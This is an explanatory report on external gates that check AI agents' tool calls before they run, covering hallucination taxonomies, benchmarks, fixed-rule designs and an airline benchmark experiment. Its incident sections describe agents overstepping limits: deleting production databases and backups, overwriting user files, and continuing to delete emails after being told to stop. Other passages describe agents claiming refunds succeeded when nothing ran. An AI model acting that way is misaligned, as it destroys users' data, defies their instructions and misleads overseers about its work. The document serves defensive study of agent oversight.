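# Structural Brakes on Language Model Agents: Can an External Gate Catch a Hallucinated Plan Before It Runs?

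## What is a structural brake, and what is it said to stop?

A structural brake is a check outside a language model agent, placed between the action the model proposes and the software that would carry it out. The model cannot skip the check because only that software can carry out the action. Advocates claim that such checks can stop a plan built on invented facts before it runs, whatever the model treated as true when it produced the plan.

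An agent here is a language model that works in a loop. The model proposes an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. Most proposals are tool calls, structured requests that name a tool, such as a function for searching a database or sending an email, and supply its arguments. The loop usually ends when the model replies without calling a tool, or when it hits an error or a limit on turns.

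### One turn of the loop

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes an example of a refund agent with a function named initiate_refund. Suppose a customer writes to a shop to say that a kettle arrived broken.

1. Read. Software puts together the text the model will work from: the shop's instructions, the customer's message, and whatever earlier steps returned.
2. Reason. The model writes some working. The customer wants money back, the shop refunds damaged goods, the order is number 7315.
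3. Propose. The model produces a tool call: initiate_refund, order 7315, $40.
4. Execute. A program outside the model reads the call and sends the request to the payment system.
5. Observe. The payment system's reply goes into the model's text, and the loop starts again.

A gate sits between steps 3 and 4. Until step 4, the refund is only text, and the shop can discard it without consequence. The gate may allow the call, block it, or hold it for a person. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, in its current developer documentation, describes how a call is held. When a tool needs approval, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool. The developer's application approves or rejects the call, and the run then continues from its saved state.

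*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) represents an agent's plan as p = Φ(b, g), where g is the goal and b is the agent's "belief state", its internal picture of the situation. The agent then chooses an action a = E(b, p), and the world moves to a new state with probabilities T(s, a), where s is the true state. The agent therefore plans and acts on b, but the action's effect depends on s. If b contains the wrong order number, the error carries into a, and the payment system acts on it. A gate sits between a and T, so it can check the action before it runs. It can also have a direct connection to s that the model lacks, through the shop's order database. A good part of the case for external gates rests on that connection, though it only helps with the parts of s that somebody has recorded.

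People often use "guardrail" for all of this, but a guardrail is any check on a model's inputs, outputs or actions, and a gate is the kind that acts before an action runs. In the diagram that accompanies OpenAI's refund example, a customer tries to trick the system into paying out $1,000. Two small classifier models, a moderation service, length limits and blacklists all check the customer's message. The honest customer with the broken kettle passes these filters, and if the model then makes up an order number, they can't catch it because they have already run.

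OpenAI does recommend something closer to a gate elsewhere in the guide. It says developers should rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change anything, how reversible the change is, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating should trigger a pause. According to the developer documentation, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that gives the final answer, so OpenAI tells developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

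### From false sentences to false actions

The term "hallucination" originally referred to fluent text from a model that nothing supports, such as a court case that never took place or a summary with a figure that is not in the original. Lin and colleagues report the usual division into factuality hallucinations, which conflict with checkable facts about the world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from what the user supplied.

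For agents, the term "hallucination" has to cover plans and actions too. Lin and colleagues define a reasoning hallucination as a plan that looks plausible but is logically flawed or unsupported. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, a set of tests for the problem, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) say an agent hallucinates when its action is unfaithful to its instructions, to the history of the interaction, or to what it currently observes. They distinguish this from ordinary mistakes, such as navigating to the wrong page in unfamiliar software, and count clicking a button that does not exist as a hallucination.

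A hallucinated plan is a proposed action or sequence of actions that rests on a fact, tool, result, permission or inference for which the agent has no support in what it received or observed, such as a record, a file or the user's own words. This definition is slightly wider than that of Zhang and colleagues, who treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones. It also includes unsupported actions that happen to be correct, as when an agent invents an account number that turns out to be right. It suits gates better because a gate must allow or block an action before anyone knows the outcome.

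A hallucinated action is more worrying than a false sentence because a reader may doubt the sentence, whereas a program will normally execute any tool call that is well formed and authorised. In one *MIRAGE-Bench* case, set in a simulated workplace, an agent has to message several colleagues about their passwords. It tries to switch from Mike Chen's chat window to Mark Johnson's, but the click fails and the screen still shows Mike's chat. The agent carries on as if the switch had worked and sends Mark's password to Mike, which is a leak even if every word of the message is accurate.

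Lin and colleagues stress that a hallucination at an intermediate step can spread and build up over later ones, because each step starts from the previous one's output. If the refund agent pays the wrong customer, the payment system correctly records a successful refund. The agent can then rely on that record for its next step, perhaps an email telling the customer who should have been paid that the money is on its way.

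### The Instruction Completion Protocol

*The Checklist You Write Forces AI to Stop* claims that an external gate can deal with all this. The post appeared in July 2026 on the forum of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, and sets out what its author calls the Instruction Completion Protocol.

The author argues that telling a model "if unsure, ask" does not work because the model does not detect when it is guessing. Asking for a confidence score has the same problem, since the score is also a self-assessment. Human instructions will always have gaps, and the author wants people to have the authority to fill them.

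People such as the tool's provider, the user and perhaps a regulator write a checklist for each action in advance. A model compares the user's request with the checklist and marks each item as known or unknown in a structured record. A separate program reads the record and executes the action only if no item is unknown. Otherwise the model asks the user about the unknown items, and the cycle repeats. An earlier thread by the same author, *If unsure, ask. Never guess*, which carries the copyright notice of the South Korean company AnnaSoft, shows the record for a blocked bank transfer. The amount, 50,000, is known from the user's instruction, and the balance, 820,000, is known from a measurement. The destination account has no source, so it is marked unknown and the decision is "ask_user".

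The author points out that an old-fashioned web form gathered the details, made sure they came from the user, and could not be submitted until every compulsory field was filled. Free-text instructions took over only the gathering. An agent's tool call can therefore have every field filled and pass every format check even though much of its content never came from the user.

The author argues that even if an attacker manipulates the model, a single unknown stops the call before it runs, whatever the model intends, because "the brake is structural". To address hallucination, the model only checks whether the text contains the values instead of writing them itself, and it must copy out its evidence when it says yes.

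The halt in this design is structural, at least if the execution code works as described, but its trigger depends on a language model's judgment of whether an item counts as known. A mistaken "known" opens the gate just as a correct one does. The author concedes much of this, acknowledging that the protocol filters what reaches the tool but does not remove all reasoning errors, and that final safety stays in deterministic code inside the tool. The earlier thread also names two weaknesses that structure cannot block: the people who write the checklist may leave something out, and the model's matching may vary from one run to the next. For both, the author relies on accountability and audit records, which help after the event.

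One reply in that thread objects that the model can help fill in a checklist but should not decide whether its own answers are good enough. It recommends a separate policy layer that takes the exact proposed call, together with verified context, and returns allow, deny, require a human, or unresolved, with unresolved treated as a stop. It also recommends tying each approval to the call's exact arguments, so that the approval no longer applies if the model later changes the call.

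The author argues from design and worked examples rather than trials, so the protocol is a useful statement of the position but weak evidence for it.

### Three claims that come apart

"The gate stops hallucinated plans" can mean at least three things, and the discussion tends to slide between them.

1. A gate can stop a forbidden action.
2. A gate can stop an action that rests on an invented fact.
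3. A gate can recognise bad reasoning as such.

If the refund agent's shop forbids refunds above $200 without a manager's approval, one line of code can compare the amount with the limit. An unapproved $900 refund then fails whether the model hallucinated, was tricked, or misread a decimal point. This is the forbidden-action claim, and it is the easiest to believe.

Invented facts are harder to catch because some look more like real ones than others. Suppose the customer never gave an order number and the model supplied one. If no such order exists, a database lookup exposes the invention. If the order belongs to someone else, an ownership check exposes it, provided the system has one. But if the customer placed two orders that month and the model simply picked one, the order exists, the customer owns it, the amount is within the limit, and the call is correctly formed. Only a comparison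 with what the customer said could show that the customer never gave that number.

Even that comparison may miss bad reasoning. For example, the order, the amount and the shop's policy might all be genuine, but the model reads a clause about goods damaged in delivery as covering a kettle the customer dropped. The mistake is in the step from the facts to the action, which the tool call doesn't show.

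Two incidents that the protocol's author recounts in the earlier thread show the difference. In one, a user asked an agent to move "Sarah's appointment", and the agent called the rescheduling tool for customer 1842, but Sarah was customer 1482. The agent was permitted to move appointments and 1842 was a valid number, but the model had produced the wrong one. In the other, a user asked an agent to book a gym class, and the agent cancelled the booking of the person ahead on the waiting list. The author calls the gym case an authorisation bug, since the gym's server should have checked who owned the booking, and anyone could have exploited the hole without an agent. An ordinary ownership rule would have stopped the cancellation, but it would not have stopped the rescheduling call if the agent had authority over every customer's appointments. A reply in *Can LLM Agents Develop Precognition?*,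 a neighbouring thread on the same forum, makes the more general point that a valid email address in a recipient field may belong to the wrong person.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't transfer to the others. A gate that enforces spending limits perfectly may still let through every invented order number if the spending is below the limit. It may also block a badly reasoned action only because the action happened to break a rule, so a count of blocked actions cannot by itself show that the gate detected bad reasoning. The Instruction Completion Protocol relates to all three claims. Its separate execution program supports the claim about forbidden actions, and its requirement that each value have a source is aimed at invented facts. The slogan about forcing AI to stop when it doesn't know sounds like the claim about bad reasoning, but the author withdraws that claim in a concession.

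### Where the idea comes from, and the gates now in use

The basic design dates from the early 1970s, when computer security researchers described the reference monitor. This mechanism checks every attempt by a program to use data or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The researchers required that it be tamper-proof, always run, and be small enough to test completely. Runtime verification later generalised this checking. Engineers state a property formally and monitor a running system for violations, and some versions also intervene.

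*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to machines that learn by trial and error. It places a shield after the learner to monitor each chosen action and correct it only if it would violate a safety specification. In another version, the shield comes first and gives the learner a list of safe actions. The shield has to look ahead. A car heading for a cliff must brake well before the edge, so the shield must rule out every state from which the fall is already unavoidable. To compute those states, it needs a formal specification of what counts as unsafe and at least a rough model of how the environment responds. This is feasible for a car and a cliff, but it is much less clear what such a model would contain for a customer service desk.

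The first widely known external checks on language models covered conversation. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) presents an open-source toolkit from the chip company Nvidia that runs as a proxy between the user and the model. One of its checks uses a model to judge whether given evidence supports an answer, and it was right in about 80% of cases in the paper's test. Another samples several answers to the same question and looks for disagreement, on the theory that a model rarely invents the same thing twice. Both checks address hallucination directly, but in text for a reader rather than in actions.

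*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) moved the check to the agent's actions. The system is a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The rule triggers before any transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a verified family member. This protects against paying a new colleague also called Bob. With rules for running code, the system intercepted over 90% of unsafe executions, though this result concerns dangerous actions rather than invented facts.

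The gates now in use fall into four rough families. Fixed rules, like those of Wang and colleagues, are code that inspects a proposed call and the system's current state. Plan verifiers test a whole sequence of steps against stated constraints before the first step runs. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts this verification at the planning stage of the loop, and puts shields, permission gates and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) at the acting stage. Judge models are separate models that score or rule on a proposed action when code cannot settle the question, such as whether an email suits its recipient. Reasoning checks examine the reasoning that led to the action. The proposal in *Can LLM Agents Develop Precognition?* belongs partly in this last family, since it would make an agent state its target, its uncertainties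 and the action's likely consequences before the system allows the action.

Real systems combine fixed rules with a model's own work. When a rule in *AGENTSPEC* is triggered, it can send the model back to re-examine its plan. The Instruction Completion Protocol applies a fixed rule to a record that a model has filled in: the record must contain no unknowns.

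## In what ways can a plan be hallucinated, and which of them can a gate see?

A gate can catch only faults that show up in something it reads. It may catch an invented order number by checking the order database, but it could catch an invented customer wish only by reading the chat, if at all. Most research on agent hallucination instead sorts errors by where in the loop they arise or by what they lead to, so the existing categories need some rearranging to show which errors a gate can catch.

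### How researchers have sorted the errors

Lin and colleagues' survey, which draws on more than 200 papers, sorts hallucinations by stage: reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication between agents. It also lists eighteen causes. Execution hallucinations include choosing a tool that doesn't exist or making up a parameter. Memory hallucinations arise when an agent relies on stored notes that are outdated or fabricated. These distinctions are useful for someone repairing an agent, but a gate sits at one point in the loop, where a made-up order number looks the same whether it came from bad notes or bad reasoning.

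Zhang and colleagues built *MIRAGE-Bench* by running agents in six existing test environments and looking for moments that tend to produce unfaithful actions, such as a click that silently fails or a goal that cannot be reached. They saved a snapshot of everything the agent could see at each moment, asked other models for the next action, and had a judge model grade the answers. The models, from 2024 and 2025, hallucinated on 26% to 44% of the snapshots. Impossible goals produced the highest rates, up to 65%, while pop-up advertisements caused almost no trouble. Because the researchers picked risky moments, the figures do not show how often agents hallucinate in ordinary use. The judge matched human labels only about 76% of the time on a sample of 160.

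For *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 693 runs from seven agent frameworks, 443 of which ended in a plausible but wrong result. They asked annotators to find the earliest step whose correction would have fixed the result. The faults fell into five categories and fourteen sub-categories. Even the annotators at first agreed on the step in only 78% of cases. The best of thirteen models found it 41.1% of the time, and on faults in tool use the five proprietary models averaged 11.6%. The set is difficult by design, because Liu and colleagues excluded every run on which four judge models fully agreed. Their definition of the faulty step also depends on how a run ends, and a gate has to decide before then.

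Two other works come closer to what a gate needs. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), on teams of agents in industrial work, sorts faults by what the step conflicts with. A factual fault contradicts the data, and a referential fault cites an object or result that appears nowhere in the earlier steps. A scope fault is an action outside the agent's role, even if its content is correct. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026), on agents that read screens and documents, defines an unsupported precondition as something the agent treats as true although it is false, absent, or drawn only from untrusted content. A condition is critical if changing it would change whether the right decision is to allow the action, ask, or block.

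That last definition suggests sorting faults by what a gate would have to read to check the condition. Some conditions can be checked from just the proposed call and the list of tools. Others require the system's current state, or the conversation, which here includes every tool result the agent has received. Still others concern facts that nobody has recorded.

### Tools and objects that do not exist

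Suppose the shop's refund tool is called initiate_refund, but the model proposes refund_order for order 7315. Or suppose it picks the right tool but adds an argument, speed: "instant", that the tool doesn't have. A gate can catch both errors by comparing the call with the tool list.

*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models choose a tool that is unavailable or wrong for the task. Four recent strong models did so in 3.9% to 8.6% of cases with a standard set of tools. Replacing the correct tool with an equivalent one under a different name raised the rates to between 19.6% and 31.4%. Models' habits about what a tool is called can override the tool list they are given. A gate that checks calls against that list would catch every call to the old name, but it would miss calls to real tools that don't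 suit the task, which the rates also include.

A missing object requires a look at the system. The call pytest test_sqlparse.py::test_tokenize asks a testing program to run one test from one file. It is perfectly well formed, and only the file shows that no such test exists. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, define this kind of fault formally:

H(a, s) = { p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false }

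Here a is the proposed action, s is the state just before it runs, and φ(a) is the set of conditions the action assumes, such as "this file exists". The function ψ checks one condition against the state. The action counts as hallucinated if H is not empty.

Shan and colleagues found 9,595 such calls among 120,801 (about 8%) in 4,398 runs of a coding agent, a sample that leaned heavily towards failed runs. Wrong files, paths and working folders accounted for 43% of these calls, missing Python modules and names for 42%, and badly formed tool requests for most of the rest.

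Shan and colleagues then tested how much it helps to read the state, using 2,508 labelled actions. A crude baseline flagged every action from which it could extract a condition, without checking whether the condition held. Its precision, the share of flagged actions that were bad, was 0.58, barely better than the 0.56 it would have scored by flagging everything. Checking the same conditions against the live files raised precision to 0.94, and the detector caught 72% of the bad actions. Most of the misses came from conditions the software failed to extract, such as a file name buried in a call to a code library.

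These results are about as good as one could hope for, but they concern an easy class of fault. The definition excludes flawed reasoning that runs without an error. The cases also came from a search for calls that had already failed, so the agent would usually have received an error message without a gate. A gate saves it a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens per recovery episode. The more dangerous outcome is a silent wrong state, in which the agent changes a system incorrectly and gets no error.

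### A name can exist and still be wrong

An invented software package name can stop causing an error once someone registers it. A programmer or coding agent installs a Python package by giving its name to a program that fetches it from PyPI, a public registry where anyone can upload packages. If a model invents a name, the installation fails when nobody has registered it, but when an attacker has, the program fetches the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

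Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 coding answers from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the package names against the live Python and JavaScript registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions referred to packages that did not exist when the model wrote the answer. In 2024 the averages were 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so the open models have caught up while the best rate has hardly changed. All five models had 104 invented names in common. These were single answers to coding questions, and an agent that can search a registry may do better.

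An existence check catches an invented name only while it is unregistered. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names, about 1%, had been registered within roughly six months. The check would have rejected those names in April but accepted them in the autumn. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

A registry can show that a package exists, but not whether it is the one the task needs. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) ran two small open models behind a detector that first checked whether a package existed and then looked at its registry entry for signs of neglect. The detector flagged package names 179 times, and in half of those cases the package was already on PyPI, so an existence check alone would have let it through. That share is probably too high, because more than half of the flags on existing packages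 were for pil, faiss and tabula. These names are correct in an import statement and wrong only as the name to install, and the detector collected names from both places. Its second check gave most weight to the number of maintainers and the presence of a link to the source code. Those are reasonable signs of a neglected or malicious package, but a reputable package can still be the wrong one for the task.

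### False assumptions about the current state

An agent can also name a real object and be wrong about its condition. A user writes, "Delete the folder Q3 Drafts. It is empty," and the agent calls delete_folder("Q3 Drafts"), but the folder's record shows one item. A gate that reads the record can stop the call if it has a rule against deleting non-empty folders.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested cases like this and others in which the request fits two records. For example, a user asks an agent to cancel the reservation for Sophia Silva when there are two. When the search returned one reservation along with a count of two, 36 earlier agents cancelled the one shown in 54% of runs. When it listed both, the figure fell to 20%. The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, never cancelled in either case. But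 when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, they cancelled in 93% to 100% of runs, about as often as when there was only one reservation.

The researchers then added a second customer, with the same name and postcode, to a standard retail test. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about one in five. A gate that relied on the same lookup would find one customer, a real account and a valid order. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every lookup available to an agent gives the same results whether one customer matches or two, the agent will go ahead without asking equally often in both cases, so it cannot ask only when two match.

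The remedy was to make the lookup ask for the customer's street and return no account until the street matched. When the user was truthful and knew the street, this eliminated the wrong changes and kept the task completion rate almost the same as with a single customer. The check could work because the two records had different streets and the user could supply the right one.

Agents can't be relied on to repair this sort of mistake later in the run. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) replaced one argument in an agent's first call with a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The tool's reply often showed the wrong city, but the agents often carried on regardless. The study used older models and simulated tools.

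### Results, permissions and preconditions

A gate can catch some faults only by comparing the call with what has already happened, so it needs the log of tool results. For example, an agent might propose send_email("Your refund of $40 has gone through") when the refund tool returned an error or never ran. Gurram found that agents reported results without having executed any call in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Much of this came from the surrounding software, which accepted an action and a final answer in the same output and so ended the run before the action took place. A developer can fix that without changing the model. Misread results are harder to catch. Code can compare two amounts, but detecting that an agent has read "your request is with the bank" as "refunded" requires interpreting the text.

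Similarly, a gate can detect some invented permissions but not others. If the model proposes a $900 refund with the argument `manager_approved: true`, a sensible gate ignores the argument and looks for the approval in a record that the model can't write to. There is usually no such record of what a user wants. Suppose the customer with the broken kettle asks for a refund and the agent also calls `cancel_subscription`, because it assumes that an unhappy customer wants to leave. The subscription exists and belongs to the customer, so the only evidence against the call is that nobody asked for it. In a similar case from *MIRAGE-Bench*, an agent seeking a colleague's approval to delete some repositories gets a question that its instructions don't cover, and it answers "1-2 weeks", an estimate that nobody had given it.

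A skipped precondition is easier to catch, at least in principle. Suppose the shop refunds a kettle only after it has come back, but the agent calls initiate_refund while the parcel is still in the post. The gate can check the shop's records for the return. This works only if someone has written the rule down, and companies tend to leave out steps that every employee already knows.

### Causes and goals

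Suppose a faulty network cable slows down a website, but the agent blames the database and calls restart_service("database"). The service exists, the agent has permission to restart it, and the command works. No record of the fault exists when the agent makes the call, so better access to the company's systems would not help the gate. Reading the agent's reasoning might reveal that it drew a firm conclusion from weak evidence, but would not reveal the real cause.

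An agent may also pursue the wrong goal without making any other error. Suppose a manager asks it to clean up the customer list, meaning that it should merge duplicates. The agent instead calls archive_customers(inactive_since: "2025-01-01") and archives several hundred real, inactive customers. Lin and colleagues call this a goal understanding hallucination and trace it partly to vague instructions. If the conversation included an earlier complaint about duplicates, a gate would have some evidence of the intended goal. Otherwise, the only way to learn what the manager meant is to ask.

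The available figures don't show what share of agent errors these last two kinds make up. Shan and colleagues exclude them by definition, and Liu and colleagues selected their runs for difficulty.

### Four incidents

In July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent, lost a user's files. It reportedly treated a folder as created when the folder did not exist, then tried to move the files into it. On Windows, moving a file to a missing folder can instead rename the file to the folder's name, so each file overwrites the one before. A check that the destination existed would have stopped the first move. If the account is right, this was hallucination in a strict sense, because the agent relied on a result it had not observed. The case is an exception, since a missing path normally gives a coding agent a harmless error.

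The best-known case from 2026 is less clear. In April, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) cites the founder's statement that the agent, running a Claude Opus model, destroyed the production database and every backup with a single call to a cloud provider. The deletion alone doesn't show whether the agent mistook the live database for a test copy, misjudged how much the command would delete, or made a bad decision based on accurate information.

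A hold on destructive calls would work in all of those cases. Lambert, a programmer, describes one he built for his own assistant. Unless a tool's description marks it as read-only, the software treats it as able to change something and holds each call to it for up to ten minutes until he approves that exact call. Lambert says this would have stopped the Cursor deletion, and it probably would have if the call had gone through the gate and the person approving it had read it properly. An agent that has the cloud provider's password and can run its own commands could bypass a gate that covers only the listed tools.

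Lambert makes the same claim about a February 2026 incident in which an agent called OpenClaw kept deleting the emails of Summer Yue, a Meta employee, after she had told it to stop. The emails were real, and her instruction was in the conversation. The agent lacked permission to continue, but an invented fact is an unlikely cause.

A false assumption about state is much easier to identify in a case from July 2026. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database. Backups saved only part of the data. A gate may not be able to detect this error from the command alone, because the same command can run in either environment and take its target from a settings file. The gate would have to find out which database the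 command would reach and compare it with a list of production systems. Antipov's own lesson concerns unrestricted permissions. An agent without credentials for the live database could not have destroyed it, even if it had made the same false assumption.

### Which faults suit a rule at run time

Even when a gate can see a fault, a gate may not be the right way to handle it. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes four tests for whether a requirement belongs in a run-time check: the event must be observable before the action executes, the rule must be determinate, the intervention must be tolerable in practice, and later review must come too late. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" passes because software can look up the vendor before the order goes out. A requirement that supplier rankings stay fair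 and open to challenge fails because no one can reduce it to a precise rule. The tests are a design aid and Koch has not tried them in an experiment, but they separate the kinds of hallucination quite well.

Calls to missing tools and objects pass the tests of observability and determinacy but usually fail the last test, because the system rejects them anyway. Package installations and file moves are exceptions. Wrong goals and invented wishes fail on determinacy. False causal steps often fail on observability, because the fact that would expose them becomes known only afterwards. Gates help most with false assumptions about state, missing approvals and skipped preconditions, when the action is hard to undo and someone has recorded the relevant fact. Tolerability also matters. A gate that asked the user to confirm the record after every lookup that might have missed a second customer would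 catch the wrong accounts, but most shops would soon switch it off.

| Kind of fault | Example call | What a gate must read | Main difficulty for a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool or argument does not exist | refund_order(7315), when the tool is initiate_refund | The call and the tool list | Little to gain, as the call usually fails anyway |
| Object does not exist | pytest test_sqlparse.py::test_tokenize | System state | Little to gain, except for installations and file moves |
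| Object exists but is the wrong one | pip install faiss | The task, and facts about the package that the registry may not hold | Existence is checkable, suitability is not |
| False assumption about current state | delete_folder("Q3 Drafts") | System state | The lookup may hide the record that matters |
| Tool result misread or invented | send_email("Your refund of $40 has gone through") | Conversation, including tool results | Free text needs interpretation |
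| Invented permission | initiate_refund(8120, $900, manager_approved: true) | A record of approvals that the model cannot write to | The organisation must keep such a record |
| Invented user wish | cancel_subscription(1482) | Conversation | No determinate rule |
| Skipped precondition | initiate_refund(7315, $40) before the kettle is back | System state and a written rule | Someone must have written the rule |
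| False causal or logical step | restart_service("database") | Often a fact that no record holds | Not observable beforehand |
| Wrong goal, valid steps | archive_customers(inactive_since: "2025-01-01") | Conversation at best, otherwise only the user knows | No determinate rule |

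## What do fixed rules at the tool call catch?

A fixed-rule gate can catch a missing approval or a skipped precondition only if the rule is state-decidable, meaning that code can check it using the proposed call and the system's current state. For example, code can check a $200 limit on unapproved refunds but not an instruction to "treat loyal customers generously."

The gate itself can be very simple. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define it as a function of three things:

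g(tool, arguments, state) → {allow, reject}

A gate is software around the agent that intercepts the model's call before it reaches the tool. The gate reads the records that the rule mentions, without changing them, and evaluates a predicate, a condition that is either true or false. If the call passes, it goes on to the tool unaltered. If it fails, the tool never runs, and the model gets a rejection with a reason instead of the tool's result. The model can then propose something else. When a system has several gates, they run in order until one rejects the call or all of them pass it. No language model takes part in the decision, so the same call in the same state always gets the same decision.

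Designers can choose what a gate does when it crashes. In Reddy and colleagues' software, a gate that crashes lets the call through. This keeps programming errors from blocking good calls, but any crash could also let a bad call through, and a bank might well prefer a gate that blocks the call instead. Designers can also choose whether the gate gives a reason for its decisions. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) describes a system that hides the gate's decisions from the model so that the model cannot use them to search for a way past the gate.

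### One gate and two calls

Much of the evidence on fixed rules comes from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025), a set of simulated customer service jobs. A language model plays the customer, and the agent under test replies and uses tools that read and change a database. In the airline jobs, a written policy allows the agent to cancel a booking only if nobody has flown any part of it and at least one of four other conditions holds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. The policy includes a warning that the booking system does not check any of these conditions.

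As a gate, the rule might look like this:

```
gate cancellation(tool, args, state):
    if tool is not cancel_reservation:         allow
    b = state.find_booking(args.id)            # read only
    if b does not exist:                       reject "no such booking"
    if any flight in b has departed:           reject "partly flown"
    if b.created is under 24 hours ago:        allow
    if the airline cancelled a flight in b:    allow
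    if b.cabin is business:                    allow
    if b has travel insurance:                 allow   # reason unknown
    reject "booking does not qualify for cancellation"
```

The benchmark sets the current time to 15:00 on 15 May 2024. Suppose the agent proposes cancel_reservation("BK201") for a business class ticket that the customer bought on 2 May. The gate finds the booking and confirms that no flight has departed. The booking is more than 24 hours old and the airline hasn't cancelled any of its flights, but the gate allows the call because the ticket is business class, and the tool cancels the booking.

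Suppose another customer writes, "I booked this morning and I've changed my mind," and the agent proposes cancel_reservation("BK305"). The booking record lists an economy ticket without insurance, created at 10:00 on 12 May, 77 hours earlier. The call fails every test, so the gate rejects it. Because the gate takes the facts from the booking record, it rejects the call whether the model relied on the customer's claim, misread the date or failed to apply the rule.

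The insurance line is the weak one because the airline's insurance covers cancellations for health or weather reasons, and a booking record has no field for the reason. The gate can confirm that a customer bought insurance but not that they are ill, so it would allow a cancellation based on an illness the agent made up. A stricter version could reject every cancellation that relies on insurance, but it would also block honest customers.

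### Rules as trigger, check and enforcement

In AGENTSPEC, the rule language from Wang and colleagues, the airline rule would come out roughly like this, where the exclamation mark means "not":

```
rule @block_ineligible_cancellation
trigger cancel_reservation
check !is_cancellable
enforce stop
end
```

The trigger can also be a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of the task. A rule that lists several checks takes effect only if all of them are true. It can stop the agent, prompt the user, send the model back to its plan or run a preset action. The rule is easy to read because the difficult logic is in is_cancellable, a Python function that somebody has to write. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a household robot may pour water only onto something that can safely get wet, and a predicate checks the object against a list of such things.

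Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules against dangerous actions by three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run code 422 times. The rules flagged 333 of those attempts, or 79%. The headline figure of over 90% is consistent with these counts if one leaves out two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. On inspection, 58 of the 333 flagged programs were harmless. The rules did worst on side-channel weaknesses, which leak secrets indirectly, for example through timing. They flagged only 3 of 25 programs in that category.

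The share of hazardous tasks that the household robot carried out fell to zero in all ten categories, from as much as 79% for breaking and dropping things. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, which seems a small loss. A simulated self-driving car obeyed the law in all eight scenarios, using rules that earlier researchers had written for those scenarios. Evaluating the predicates took one to three milliseconds, while the runs took roughly 10 to 25 seconds, so gates of this kind add little delay.

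### Permissive and self-enforcing tools

Whether an agent needs a gate depends on the tool it calls. A permissive tool carries out any well-formed call, even one that the organisation's policy forbids. For example, the airline's cancellation tool will cancel a booking that does not qualify for cancellation. A self-enforcing tool checks the policy itself. Barres and colleagues' benchmark also includes a shop with tools of this kind, which reject requests to cancel an order that is no longer pending.

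When the agent makes a forbidden call to the shop's tools, it gets an error it can react to. The airline's tools carry out the forbidden call and return success even though the resulting state is wrong, so the booking disappears and the agent tells the customer that all is well. A gate would mostly repeat existing checks for the shop, but it may be the only check for the airline.

In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) counted 32 validation checks in the shop's tools and 18 in the airline's. Cao suggests that the difference comes from the policies. What a customer may do with a shop order depends on a single status field, while airline rules combine fare, timing, insurance and membership, which makes them harder to build into tools. Cao acknowledges that two domains are too few to establish this. If the explanation is right, it is a problem for advocates of gates, because the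 tools that most need a gate would tend to be those whose rules are hardest to write as code.

### The airline experiment

Reddy and colleagues provide the most detailed test of fixed rules on permissive tools. They ran the 50 airline jobs with gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, as the agent. It attempted each job five times without gates and five times with four gates. One gate enforced the cancellation rule. The others blocked changes to the number of passengers, baggage updates that broke the allowance, and changes to any record the agent had not yet read in that session. A run counted as a success if it passed the benchmark's check of the final state.

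Without gates, 78% of the failures were silent wrong states. Adding gates raised the success rate from 29.6% (74 of 250 runs) to 42.0% (105 of 250), and the share of jobs that the agent got right on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. In a replication with new random seeds and fifteen runs per job, the success rate rose similarly, from 30.8% to 43.1%. This rules out a lucky set of runs as the explanation, but the replication used the same 50 jobs, so the rules may simply happen to suit them.

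If the gates caused the improvement, it should appear in the jobs where a gate blocked something, and most of it did. At least one gate fired in 26 jobs, or 52%, and success there rose by 19.2 points. In the other 24 jobs it rose by 5.0 points, a change small enough to be chance. Weighting each change by its share of the jobs gives the overall rise:

0.52 × 19.2 + 0.48 × 5.0 = 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4

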